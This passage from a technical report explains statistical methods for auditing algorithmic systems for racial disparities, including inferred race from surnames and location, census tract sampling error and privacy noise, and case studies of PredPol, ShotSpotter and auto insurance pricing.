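The likely reason is that mislabelled voters did not pay their group's average premium. BIFSG uses location, so it tends to label Black voters correctly in heavily Black ZIP codes and miss those in mostly white ones. If premiums are higher in the heavily Black ZIP codes, the Black voters it labels correctly tend to be those who face the highest prices. This between-area bias is strong here because premiums depend largely on location. Weighting would probably have been more accurate, but the paper tested only single labels.

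Inferred race still overstated the gap for Black voters after adjusting for age and gender. The gap was $2.55 with self-reported race and $3.26 with inferred race. Adding each ZIP code's median income, poverty and unemployment reduced these to $1.74 and $2.27, an overstatement of 31%. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted estimates were almost the same with either measure of race. Inferred race can therefore give accurate estimates for some groups but not others in the same regression.

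Xin and colleagues then checked how the errors varied between ZIP codes. In a ZIP code with an average racial mix, the labels undercounted Black voters by about 541. For every 100 Black voters above the number that the average mix would predict, the labelled count rose by 22 relative to the true count. On this pattern, the labels undercount Black voters in most ZIP codes but overcount them where their number exceeds the prediction by more than about 2,400. For white voters, the relative rise was 18 per 100. Adjusting for income, poverty and unemployment reduced the rise to 18 per 100 for Black voters and 13 per 100 for white voters.

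The errors that racial mix did not explain were still associated with premium differences that race did not explain, so an auditor can't assume they will average out in a large sample. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about health care after examining delays in recording race among more than 5 million American patients. BIFSG was relatively accurate for individuals, but using it to fill in missing race did not significantly reduce errors in measured disparities across all the health outcomes studied.

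### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that auditors should usually report a range of possible gaps because race probabilities come from one dataset and outcomes from another. Adding more data to either dataset would not show how race and outcome are related among people with the same surname and address.

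The method applies the Duncan-Davis bounds to each group of people who share a surname and a tract. Suppose the system approves 60% of one such group. If the auditor estimates the group's Black share from the tract alone, at 50%, the approval rate for its Black members could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. If the surname raises the estimated share to 80%, the rate must be between 50% and 75%. The auditor then combines the bounds across all surnames and tracts.

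The ranges can still be too wide to show whether a disparity exists. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range included both the true gap and zero. The data lacked surnames, so they could not use BISG, which might have narrowed the ranges. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

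### Comparing surnames within an area

A single estimate requires a further assumption. McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area who share any other recorded characteristics. For party registration, this means that white voters called Smith and Thomas in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. Weighting instead assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname in the same area, so Black and white Smiths would be equally likely to be Democrats, which is much less plausible.

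Suppose that in one tract, people with one surname are 80% likely to be Black and the system flags 26% of them. People with another surname are 20% likely to be Black and the system flags 14%. Under BIRDiE's assumption, the two unknown rates satisfy

$$0.26 = 0.8B + 0.2W, \qquad 0.14 = 0.2B + 0.8W,$$

which gives 30% for Black residents and 10% for others. This is Goodman's regression with surnames in place of tracts. Because everyone lives in the same tract, differences between neighbourhoods can't create the gap. With thousands of surnames, BIRDiE has far more equations than unknowns. In its fuller versions it estimates rates for each area, borrowing information from other areas where data are sparse.

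McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The estimated difference was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with thresholding and 48.5 with BIRDiE. Using smaller areas improved the estimates only slightly with any of the methods. For estimating this difference, having race probabilities that were right on average mattered more than having probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

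BIRDiE's assumption fails if a system or its operators respond to names, as when an employer rejects applicants with names that sound Black. It can also fail when surnames reflect differences within a racial category, such as country of origin among Asian Americans. Auditors can partly account for this by sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes.

Later work has adapted these methods to other problems:

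- **Location affects the outcome.** *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) includes an option that estimates race from surname alone. That removes the dependence on boundaries, but makes the estimates less precise.
- **No surname statistics exist.** *ℓBISG* (2026) uses lists of names associated with each group instead. On voter files from Florida and North Carolina it performed as well as standard BISG.

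### LinkedIn's encrypted audits

Even a rough estimate of someone's race is sensitive information. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn audits its ranking systems without storing race estimates for individual members. About 6% of its American members have reported their race. LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of these reports, then combines all of them with BISG probabilities based on ZIP code areas.

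One team at LinkedIn calculates and encrypts the race probabilities, and another encrypts the ranking system's results. The software matches the two sets of records using encrypted member IDs, then deletes the IDs. The first team can multiply the encrypted results by the race probabilities and add up the products without reading the results. The second team decrypts only the totals.

LinkedIn tested two systems. In one that ranks members, it found no sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members were ranked too low or too high in the top six places. In one that recommends items, it found no significant difference in quality between six racial groups, but every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. This is probably because LinkedIn had excluded members abroad and in states with restrictive privacy laws, so the people it tested were not typical of the system's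 users.

Encryption protects LinkedIn's members but does not correct the estimates. Two of LinkedIn's choices also make a real disparity easier to miss. It uses weighting, which understates a gap when a system treats members of one group worse than members of another with similar surnames and neighbourhoods. It also counts a difference as statistically significant only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, although a difference can be significant even when they do.

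### Regulators and inferred race

US law generally bars lenders from requiring applicants for car loans, credit cards or student loans to state their race, although lenders must record it for mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, therefore used BISG to support a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which Ally settled for $98 million. By 2016 the Bureau had also brought cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota. Critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities, and Republican staff of a congressional committee called it "junk science" in a 2015 report.

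Insurance regulators later took up the idea. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms and external data. According to Xin and colleagues, a draft regulation of September 2023 would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG every year and use it in a regression. A statistically significant gap above a set size would have triggered a search for the data responsible. In June 2024 an industry group proposed an alternative that allowed a wider choice of methods and control variables.

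New York's insurance regulator was less prescriptive. In a circular letter of July 2024, it encouraged insurers to test for disproportionate effects on protected groups and allowed them to infer who belonged to those groups using "accepted statistical methodologies". It did not expect them to collect more data on race for this purpose.

The procedure in the Colorado draft was close to the one Xin and colleagues tested, although it covered life insurance and used different control variables. In their car insurance data, the procedure they tested overstated the gap for Black drivers by 28% after adjusting for age and gender. An overstatement like this, caused by where the labelling errors fell, could push an insurer over the regulator's limit. In a market where the within-area bias was stronger, an insurer could pass the same test while treating Black customers worse than their neighbours.

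## Errors in tract data and where audits depart from Census Bureau guidance

An insurer that infers race with BISG and an auditor who compares tracts directly both rely on the Census Bureau's figures for small areas, which contain errors. ACS estimates come from a sample, so they differ from the true values by chance. The 2020 census aimed to count everyone, but the Bureau then altered the counts slightly to protect privacy. In an audit of tracts, the sampling error is usually far larger than the error added for privacy.

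### Why tract samples are small

Until 2000, about one household in six received a long census form with questions on income, education and housing. The American Community Survey replaced that form but reaches fewer households in each tract. In the 2007–2011 file, the average tract had about 135 completed interviews over five years, compared with about 280 housing units in the 2000 sample, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. *Patterns and causes of uncertainty in the American Community Survey* found that tract margins of error were on average 75% larger than in 2000.

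Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the drop from 280 to 135 would by itself widen the margins by about 44%. Much of the rest of the increase comes from compromises the Bureau made between cost, speed and precision. For example, in most places it sends interviewers to only some of the households that don't respond. Each of those interviews then represents several households, which makes the estimates less stable.

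A sample of 135 households is adequate for some purposes. If the Bureau had drawn them purely at random and half of them rented, the margin of error for the share who rent would be about 7 percentage points. But if Black households make up a tenth of the tract, an auditor estimating their poverty rate would have only 13 or 14 interviews. With a poverty rate of 20%, the margin would be about 18 points.

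Spielman and Folch (2015) report in *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization* that the margin of error for the estimated number of children under five living in poverty was larger than the estimate in more than 72% of tracts.

### From a margin of error to a standard error

The Bureau measures sampling error by recalculating each estimate 80 times, each time changing how much the respondents count. If $\hat\theta$ is the published estimate and $\hat\theta_r$ the result of recalculation $r$, the standard error is

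$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{4}{80}\sum_{r=1}^{80}(\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta)^2}.$$

*Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index* explains that the published margin of error is 1.645 times the standard error. The multiplier is 1.645 because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of its centre. An auditor can recover the standard error by dividing the margin by 1.645. Dividing by 1.96, the multiplier for 95% intervals, makes the standard error 16% too small.

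Auditors often need a share that they have to calculate from two estimates. If $A$ is the number of Black residents, $B$ the total number of residents and $p = A/B$, the Bureau's approximation is

$$MOE_p = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{MOE_A^2 - p^2\,MOE_B^2}.$$

Suppose a tract has an estimated 4,000 residents, with a margin of error of 310, and an estimated 1,840 Black residents, with a margin of error of 424. The Black share is 46%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

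The Census Bureau points out that these margins measure only sampling error. They do not account for mistakes such as a respondent misremembering last year's income, or for any differences between households that responded and those that refused.

### Where the estimates are worst

Errors in tract data tend to be larger in the neighbourhoods that audits of race and income are most concerned with. If the errors were equally large everywhere, they would mainly add random variation to an audit.

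Folch, Arribas-Bel and colleagues, in *Spatial Variation in the Quality of American Community Survey Estimates*, examined tract estimates of median household income for 2006 to 2010. The estimates were less certain in poorer areas than in richer ones, in the South than in the North, and in city centres than in suburbs. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for the number of responses, so interviewing the same number of households in every tract would not remove them. Wide variation in incomes within a tract, for example, also makes the median harder to estimate.

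Donegan, Chun and Griffith (2021), in *Modeling Community Health with Areal Data*, compared the quality of estimates of income, education and health insurance across American counties and across the 296 tracts of Milwaukee County, Wisconsin. Estimates for majority-Black, Hispanic and American Indian areas tended to be less precise than those for majority-white areas. Education in Milwaukee was an exception, because some of the city's poorer tracts had hardly any college graduates and the standard error of a percentage is smallest near 0% or 100%.

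The quality of the estimates also depended on the topic. Milwaukee's tract estimates of health insurance were much less reliable than those of education, and many had standard errors larger than the typical difference between tracts. On a map of such estimates, a lot of chance variation looks like real differences between neighbourhoods.

Dropping tracts with large margins of error changes which people an audit covers. If the tracts with the least reliable estimates are disproportionately poor and Black, dropping them excludes many of the residents whom a biased system would be most likely to harm. An auditor who drops tracts should report how the remaining ones differ from the full set.

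### Is the tract majority Black?

Many audits sort tracts into two groups, such as majority Black and majority white. This hides the uncertainty in the data, because a tract estimated to be 51% Black gets the same label as one estimated to be 95% Black.

In the tract with an estimated Black share of 46% and a margin of 10 points, the standard error is 10/1.645 = 6.08 points. The majority line is 4 points above the estimate, or 0.66 standard errors. If the error has a normal distribution and the auditor knows nothing else about the tract, the probability that its true share exceeds 50% is

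$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{50-46}{6.08}\right) = 1-\Phi(0.66) \approx 0.26,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tract has roughly a one-in-four chance of being majority Black. With the same margin, other estimates give these probabilities:

| Estimated Black share | Probability of a Black majority |
|---|---|
| 30% | Less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 46% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 54% | 74% |
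| 60% | 95% |

Information about similar tracts can change the answer. Suppose the Black shares of similar tracts in the city average 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An estimate of 46% is then more likely to be too high than too low, because more tracts have true shares below 46% than above it. Combining this information with the survey estimate lowers the probability of a Black majority to about 14%.

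An auditor can often avoid the problem by using tract figures from the 2020 census, which have no sampling error because it asked for everyone's race, although they become less accurate as people move. An auditor can also use each tract's Black share instead of a label such as "majority Black". If the audit needs two groups, rerunning it without tracts that are 40% to 60% Black shows whether tracts with uncertain labels affect the result.

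### How errors weaken a disparity

A regression on the share itself needs no cut-off, but the error remains. Random errors spread the estimated shares over a wider range than the true ones while the outcomes stay the same, so the fitted line is flatter than it should be.

Let $x$ be the true group share, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the error in the published share and $b$ the true slope. If the errors are unrelated to the true shares and to the outcomes, the measured slope in a large sample of tracts is

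$$b_{\text{measured}} = \lambda b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}.$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is called the reliability. Suppose approval rates fall by 4 points for every 10-point rise in Black share, a slope of −0.40, and every tract's estimate has a margin of 10 points:

| | Standard deviation of true shares | Reliability | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated city | 20 points | 0.92 | −0.37 |
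| More uniform suburb | 8 points | 0.63 | −0.25 |

The system treats the two places identically, but an auditor comparing them would conclude that it is fairer in the suburb. Using more tracts would make the auditor more confident in this wrong conclusion.

The published margins of error allow a simple correction. The auditor squares each tract's standard error, averages the squares and subtracts the result from the variance of the published shares. In the suburb, the published shares have a variance of 101 and the average squared standard error is 37, so the reliability is (101 − 37)/101 = 0.63. Dividing −0.25 by 0.63 recovers the true slope of −0.40.

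### How errors create a disparity

Donegan and colleagues note that in a regression with several variables, errors can shrink a coefficient, exaggerate it or change its sign. Random error therefore doesn't always make a system look fairer.

This matters because auditors often adjust for income to see whether a racial gap remains. Suppose a system responds only to a tract's income, and that income and Black share have a correlation of −0.6. The auditor knows each tract's Black share exactly, but 30% of the variation in the published incomes is sampling error. In units of one standard deviation of the true values, the regression finds:

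| | True effect on the outcome | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Black share | 0 | −0.24 |

If income explains the whole difference in outcomes between neighbourhoods, errors in the tract income figures can still make race appear to matter. The errors weaken the measured effect of income, and part of that effect shows up as an effect of Black share, which is correlated with income. The auditor would then wrongly report that Black neighbourhoods fare worse than others with the same income. A disparity that remains after adjusting for tract income is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, unless the auditor has allowed for errors in the income figures.

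A statistical model can allow for errors in tract estimates by estimating each tract's true value and the regression together. Such models move unreliable estimates toward a more typical value, and the choice of that value affects the results. When Donegan and colleagues moved Milwaukee's health insurance estimates toward the county average, the model adjusted every majority-Black and Hispanic inner-city tract in the same direction. A model that used nearby tracts avoided this pattern.

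A simpler check is to add random errors of the right size to every published figure, rerun the audit hundreds of times and see how much the result varies. The average of those results isn't a corrected estimate, because the published figures already contain one set of errors and the check adds a second. In the suburb, it would weaken the slope from −0.25 to about −0.19. That further drop shows which way errors distort the result, and the auditor can project the trend backwards to estimate the slope without them.

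### Smaller samples and rising segregation

Sampling error also affects comparisons over time. Several studies found that American neighbourhoods had become more segregated by income after 2000. They compared tract data from the 2000 long form with data from the ACS, which had a much smaller sample.

In a city with no income segregation, exactly half the households in every tract would earn more than the city's median. In a sample, the share might be 46% in one tract and 53% in another, and the dissimilarity index would count these differences as segregation. The index averages about 0.05 with random samples of 280 households per tract and about 0.07 with samples of 135, an increase of more than 40% with no change in the city. In a segregated city, the error would be smaller relative to the true index but would still push the result upward.

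Logan, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *The Uptick in Income Segregation*, used complete records from the 1940 census to simulate how sample size affects measured segregation, then applied corrections to recent data. The smaller ACS samples exaggerated the evidence of rising segregation on every measure tested. The exaggeration was especially large for African Americans, because dividing a tract's sample by race leaves even fewer households. *Has Income Segregation Really Increased?* (2018) raised the same concern about the trend after 2000.

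Correcting for sample size may not be enough to establish the trend in income segregation. In *It is Surprisingly Difficult to Measure Income Segregation*, Leung-Gagne and reardon (2022) identified two larger biases that work in the opposite direction to sample-size bias. One comes from errors in reported income, which place some households in the wrong income group and make neighbourhoods look more alike. The other comes from pooling several years of answers. They concluded that the trend is unclear when all three biases are considered.

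An audit that follows a system over several years can make the same mistake. Suppose a company measures how strongly its service areas separate rich and poor neighbourhoods, and the Bureau collects fewer responses in the second period. The measured separation could rise even if the company changed nothing.

### Noise in the 2020 census

The census doesn't have this sampling problem for race, but its counts can reveal personal information. If a block has only one Asian household, a table of race by age could disclose the ages of everyone in that household.

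In the three censuses before 2020, the Census Bureau protected people's privacy mainly by swapping the records of similar households in different places. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, gives the example of swapping an Asian household in a town with one in the next block that matches it in every respect except race. The town's totals stay correct, but the racial make-up of both blocks is slightly wrong.

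For 2020 the Bureau switched to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's answers can affect the published results. It works in two steps:

1. The Bureau adds a small random number, positive or negative, to each count in a large set of tables.
2. Software adjusts the results so that they are whole numbers, none is negative, and blocks add up to block groups, tracts and larger areas.

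State populations stay exact. The second step can introduce its own bias, because replacing negative counts with zero makes very small groups too large on average, and the software then has to reduce larger counts to keep the totals consistent. Some areas therefore look more mixed than they are.

The noise matters much less in larger areas. An error of five people changes a group's share by 12.5 percentage points in a block of 40 residents, but by about 0.1 points in a tract of 4,000. The Bureau tuned the system so that, in block groups of about 450 to 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group would be within 5 points of the original count at least 95% of the time. Five points is about 24 people in a block group of 475, and an error of 24 people in a tract of 4,000 would be 0.6 points, compared with the ACS margin of 10 points in the earlier example.

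Kenny, McCartan and colleagues evaluated the system independently in 2024, using test versions of the 2010 census. The system's final counts were about as accurate as those produced by swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other census errors, such as failing to count some people, but they could be substantial in places with few residents.

Auditors can therefore usually ignore the noise when comparing the racial make-up of tracts, but not when using single blocks, for instance to infer race or to estimate who lives near a facility. The Bureau advises combining blocks into larger areas before using them.

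### From noise to coarser data

Under current policy, the next census will not use this system. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the order of 4 June that restricted the Bureau's methods, bans noise in every statistical product. The preferred alternative is "coarsening", which means rounding figures, reporting ranges, or combining categories or areas. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. Swapping, the Bureau's earlier method, is also banned because it counts as noise.

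According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau intends to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and use public comments to decide what to test. It plans to change the ACS gradually and finish by 2029. The order doesn't affect data already published, including the 2020 census.

The Census Bureau (2026) set a release date of 29 October for the one-year 2025 ACS file, which it had delayed indefinitely in August. The five-year file normally follows in December, but the Bureau is now aiming for January 2027. Quinterno expects that file to mix data protected under the old and new standards.

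The Department says that noise undermined public confidence in its statistics. Its critics expect the alternative, coarsening, to do more harm. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was guaranteed to reduce detail drastically and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable (Aspen Public Radio, 2026). In August, Bureau officials conceded that they would no longer be able to publish some data they had released in the past, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030.

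Privacy is also in dispute. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, argue that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 standards. The Bureau had called those standards insufficient after simulated attacks showed that someone could reconstruct individual records from published tables.

How much information auditors lose will depend on how the Bureau coarsens the data. Rounding counts to the nearest 100 would make figures for a block of 40 people useless but would barely affect a tract of 4,000, where a group's share would be off by little more than a percentage point at most. Reporting Black shares in ranges such as 40–60% would hide whether a tract in that range is majority Black. Combining tracts would bring back the scale effect, with the Bureau choosing the new areas.

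The Bureau would most often have to withhold small counts, such as the number of Black residents in an almost entirely white tract. Software that drops incomplete rows would remove those tracts from the audit. Quinterno points out that when the Bureau withholds one figure, it must also withhold others to stop readers from finding the first by subtraction.

The ban does not reduce sampling error. A tract with 135 interviews has the same margin of error whether or not the Bureau adds noise, so the ban is unlikely to make the ACS income data that auditors use noticeably more accurate.

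### What the Bureau advises

The Bureau's handbooks for ACS users contain four pieces of advice that bear directly on neighbourhood audits.

An estimate should appear with its margin of error, or at least with a warning if the margin is large. In *Navigating Statistical Uncertainty*, a study of how urban planners use the ACS, Jurjevich, Griffin and colleagues (2018) recommend that anyone who leaves out the margins say so.

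**Test differences.** To compare two independent estimates, divide the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat x_1-\hat x_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}}.$$

The difference is significant at the 90% level if $z$ is above 1.645 or below −1.645. Suppose one tract has a median income of $52,000 with a margin of $9,000, and another has $61,000 with a margin of $8,000. The standard errors are $5,471 and $4,863, so $z$ is −1.23 and the data don't show which tract is richer. The incomes would have to differ by about $12,000 for the difference to be significant. Under a rule like LinkedIn's, which requires that the two ranges not overlap, they would have to differ by $17,000.

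Auditors can reduce the margin of error by combining areas, categories or years, but they lose detail. Suppose four tracts of equal population have estimated Black shares of 46%, 30%, 62% and 42%, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Their combined share is 45%, with a margin of about 5 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that the combined area isn't majority Black, but the combined estimate doesn't show that one tract's estimated share is 62%.

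Combining neighbouring tracts reduces sampling error but can worsen the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP), in which results depend on how boundaries are drawn. Spielman and Folch developed software that combines tracts to reduce their margins of error. *Examining select sociodemographic characteristics of sub-county geographies for public health surveillance* describes a simpler method that merges tracts into areas of at least 5,000 people and then at least 20,000. The researchers sorted areas into classes by the share of residents aged 65 or over. After the first step, 465 of 12,292 tracts in five states (3.8%) were in an area at least three classes away from their own. These tracts might be the ones an auditor needs to find if a system treats older people badly.

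Combining years can also hide changes in a neighbourhood. The Bureau advises auditors comparing two five-year files to choose periods that don't overlap. The files for 2016–2020 and 2017–2021 share four years of answers, so most of their respondents are the same and the formula for $z$ doesn't apply.

The 2015–2019 ACS file uses the 2010 tract boundaries, while the 2016–2020 file uses the 2020 boundaries. An auditor should assign addresses to tracts using the same boundaries as the file.

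### How three audits compare

The Urban Institute's studies of automated home valuations rely on sorting tracts by their majority group. The 2020 study covered Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, D.C., and found that the models' errors were larger, as a percentage of the sale price, in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. A 2022 follow-up added data on the homes' condition and still found a gap. Both studies labelled tracts by their estimated racial make-up, and neither allowed for the chance that a tract near 50% had the wrong label.

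This omission is unlikely to have produced the gap. Suppose valuation errors rise steadily from 10% of a home's price in an all-white tract to 14% in an all-Black one. A city has 100 tracts in each group, of which 90 are clearly on one side, with average Black shares of 85% and 15%. The other ten in each group have true shares of 53% and 47%, and sampling error puts all twenty in the wrong group:

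| | Majority-Black tracts | Majority-white tracts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 13.27% | 10.73% | 2.54 points |
| With 20 wrong labels | 13.25% | 10.75% | 2.50 points |

A tenth of the labels are wrong, but they shrink the measured gap only slightly because tracts just above and just below 50% have similar valuation errors. If valuation errors jumped at 50%, the wrong labels would shrink the gap by a fifth. The risk is greater if a valuation study adjusts for tract income and concludes that race matters separately, because errors in the income estimates could then create part of the gap.

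In 2024 WIRED published an analysis of ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that uses software to detect gunfire and alert the police. Reporters matched a leaked list of more than 25,000 sensor locations to ACS data. They found that almost 70% of people living in a neighbourhood with at least one sensor were Black or Latino, and that nearly three-quarters of these neighbourhoods were majority non-white. The article gave both figures without margins of error.

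The missing margin of error hardly matters for the 70% figure. If a thousand neighbourhoods of equal population each had an independent margin of 10 points, their combined share would have a margin of only 0.3 points. The second figure is less certain because it depends on a 50% cut-off. Sampling error could put neighbourhoods near 50% on the wrong side, and these mistakes would cancel out only if similar numbers crossed in each direction. But correcting them could not plausibly reduce three-quarters to a minority.

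Comparing the areas near the sensors with the rest of each city matters more. If 70% of residents near the sensors are Black or Latino, the disparity is much smaller in a city where 65% of all residents are Black or Latino than in one where 30% are. ShotSpotter's makers say that police choose the areas to cover using records of past shootings. Testing that explanation would require comparing neighbourhoods with similar levels of gun violence, and errors in small-area data would matter much more in that comparison.

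The 2025 study of property appraisals in Cincinnati, described at the start of this report, is the most exposed of the three to errors in tract data. It correlated a model's errors with income, poverty and other characteristics of 160 tracts. A standard correlation treats each tract's ACS estimates as exact. The study also used the 2016–2020 ACS data, which have wider margins of error because the pandemic disrupted collection in 2020.

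Random errors in one variable multiply a correlation by the square root of that variable's reliability. If the reliability of tract income were 0.7, a true correlation of 0.18 would shrink to about 0.15. With 160 tracts, a correlation needs to be about 0.155 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this error could make a significant disparity appear insignificant. A strong correlation would remain significant, but the study aimed to check whether the model performs comparably across communities, and a weak correlation would suggest that it does. Using the published margins of error to estimate each variable's reliability would show how large a disparity could have gone undetected.

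## When an AI system's own map does not match census tracts

Few AI systems work in census tracts, so even with perfect tract figures, an auditor would usually have outcomes for one set of places and population data for another. PredPol, a program that predicted for police where crime would occur, used small squares on a grid. Car insurers use ZIP codes or their own territories. A ride-hailing trip often starts in one tract and ends in another, and a facial-recognition camera scans whoever walks past, wherever they live.

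### Dividing by land or by homes

The quickest way to connect two maps is to lay one over the other and divide each count in proportion to land. This area-weighted conversion is a crosswalk, like those for tracts that change between censuses, but its weights come from land instead of residents:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{land of area } i \text{ inside tract } j}{\text{total land of area } i}.$$

It assumes an even density, with as many people or policies per acre in one part of the area as in another.

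Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies in a ZIP code with 2,000 homes. Tract A contains 70% of the land, including a large park, and tract B contains 60% of the homes:

| | Land | Homes | Policies, by land | Policies, by homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tract A | 70% | 800 | 700 | 400 |
| Tract B | 30% | 1,200 | 300 | 600 |

If households in both tracts are equally likely to hold a policy, the housing weights are right and half of the homes in each tract have one. Using land weights, the auditor would instead estimate 88% in tract A and 25% in tract B. If tract B has more Black residents, the auditor would report that the insurer avoids Black neighbourhoods.

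Housing weights assume equal take-up, so they give both tracts the same rate whatever the insurer does. If the insurer really had 700 policies in tract A because it turned away applicants from tract B, the weights would hide that.

Averaging prices causes a different problem. Suppose a tract has 400 homes in a ZIP code where a policy costs $1,000 and 600 in one where it costs $1,300. The tract's weighted average is $1,180, which nobody pays. This averaging usually narrows the price gaps between neighbouring tracts.

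Converting the population figures to the company's areas is often safer than converting the outcomes to census tracts. Most census blocks are small enough to fit inside a single ZIP code, so an auditor can add up their race counts for each area. Income is harder to convert because the ACS does not publish data for blocks.

### Crime predictions on a grid

PredPol recommended that officers patrol particular 500-by-500-foot squares during particular shifts. The Markup (2021), a technology news site, worked with Gizmodo on the first independent audit of PredPol's actual predictions in cities around the country, which Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The final data covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021.

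Each square covered just under six acres, about one city block. The block groups in the data averaged 28 blocks and 1,600 residents, but they were the smallest areas with recent figures on race and income. The reporters looked up the block group at the centre of each square, counted the predictions in each block group and compared the most-targeted 5% with the whole jurisdiction.

In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the jurisdiction as a whole. This was true of Black residents in 25 jurisdictions and of Latino residents in 21, just over half. The median correlations across jurisdictions were weak, at 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. Unlike the home-valuation and ShotSpotter analyses, this one allowed for sampling error. The reporters repeated it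 with the upper and lower ends of the ACS margins of error and published the lowest result.

The mismatch between squares and block groups could bias these results in several directions. For example, if the squares fell on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents, the block group averages would understate the disparity. The Markup tested this by repeating part of the analysis with single blocks. It only had block counts from the 2010 census, so it used 135 block groups, 2% of the total, whose racial make-up had changed little since then. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block, compared with about 68 expected if blocks were chosen at random.

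The pattern was stronger in majority-white block groups, where it held in 36 of 46. In one part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction for a majority-white block group fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. In these places the relationship had the same direction within areas as between them, so averaging hid part of it. But stable block groups may not be typical of the rest. Newer block counts from the 2020 census would allow a fuller test.

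Predictions for places where nobody lives are harder to interpret. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many prediction squares covered shopping centre car parks and sports fields in affluent white neighbourhoods, and the audit attributed them to the people living nearby. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many predictions concerned drink-driving and traffic on main roads. In both places, this made white residents look more heavily targeted than they were. The Markup found these problems while examining the ten jurisdictions that did not follow the general trend. The other 28 jurisdictions needed the same check, because the same error would exaggerate the disparity wherever a shopping centre stands beside a Black neighbourhood.

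A block group's count also depends on how much land it covers. One that is half a mile on each side has room for about 28 squares, and one that is two miles on each side has room for about 446. A large suburban block group can therefore rank among the most targeted even if it has few predictions per square mile. If such areas are mostly white, using the count would also understate the disparity.

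Squares near a boundary add a smaller error. If the squares' centres are spread evenly across a block group half a mile wide, about a third of the squares extend into a neighbouring block group. The real proportion may be higher, because boundaries often follow main roads, which have many of the shops and car parks that attract predictions.

One part of the audit needed no population data for block groups. The reporters mapped 4,001 public and subsidised housing sites and counted the predictions at each location. In ten jurisdictions, the software predicted crime on blocks with public housing nearly every day that the department used it. These counts are stronger evidence about public housing than the block group comparison is about race.

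PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts by mistake, and that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports generated after those departments had stopped using the software. The Markup kept the Jacksonville predictions because the department had received them, and it had already removed predictions outside the dates of use it had confirmed. MacDonald added that the software has no information on race and that squares appear where residents report more crime, but none of these objections concerned the choice of areas.

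A map of predictions also differs from a map of where officers policed. Almost every department refused to release records of how officers responded to predictions. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to fewer than 2% of them.

### Car insurance by ZIP code

The ProPublica investigation of car insurance mentioned at the start of this report was a joint project with the magazine Consumer Reports, published in 2017. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* sets out the method. The reporters obtained quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, in ZIP codes across four states. State regulators supplied the average liability payout per insured car in each ZIP code. The reporters then compared quotes in minority ZIP codes with quotes in other ZIP codes that had similar payouts:

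| State | Definition of a minority ZIP code | Companies charging at least 10% more in risky minority ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Over 50% minority | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | Over 50% minority | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | Over 66% minority | 9 of 18 |
| California | Over 66% minority, with low incomes and many uninsured drivers | 8 of 21 |

ZIP codes are a suitable unit for the prices because the data contained one quote per company for each ZIP code. Converting those quotes to tracts would only copy or blend them. ZIP codes are less suitable for the measure of risk.

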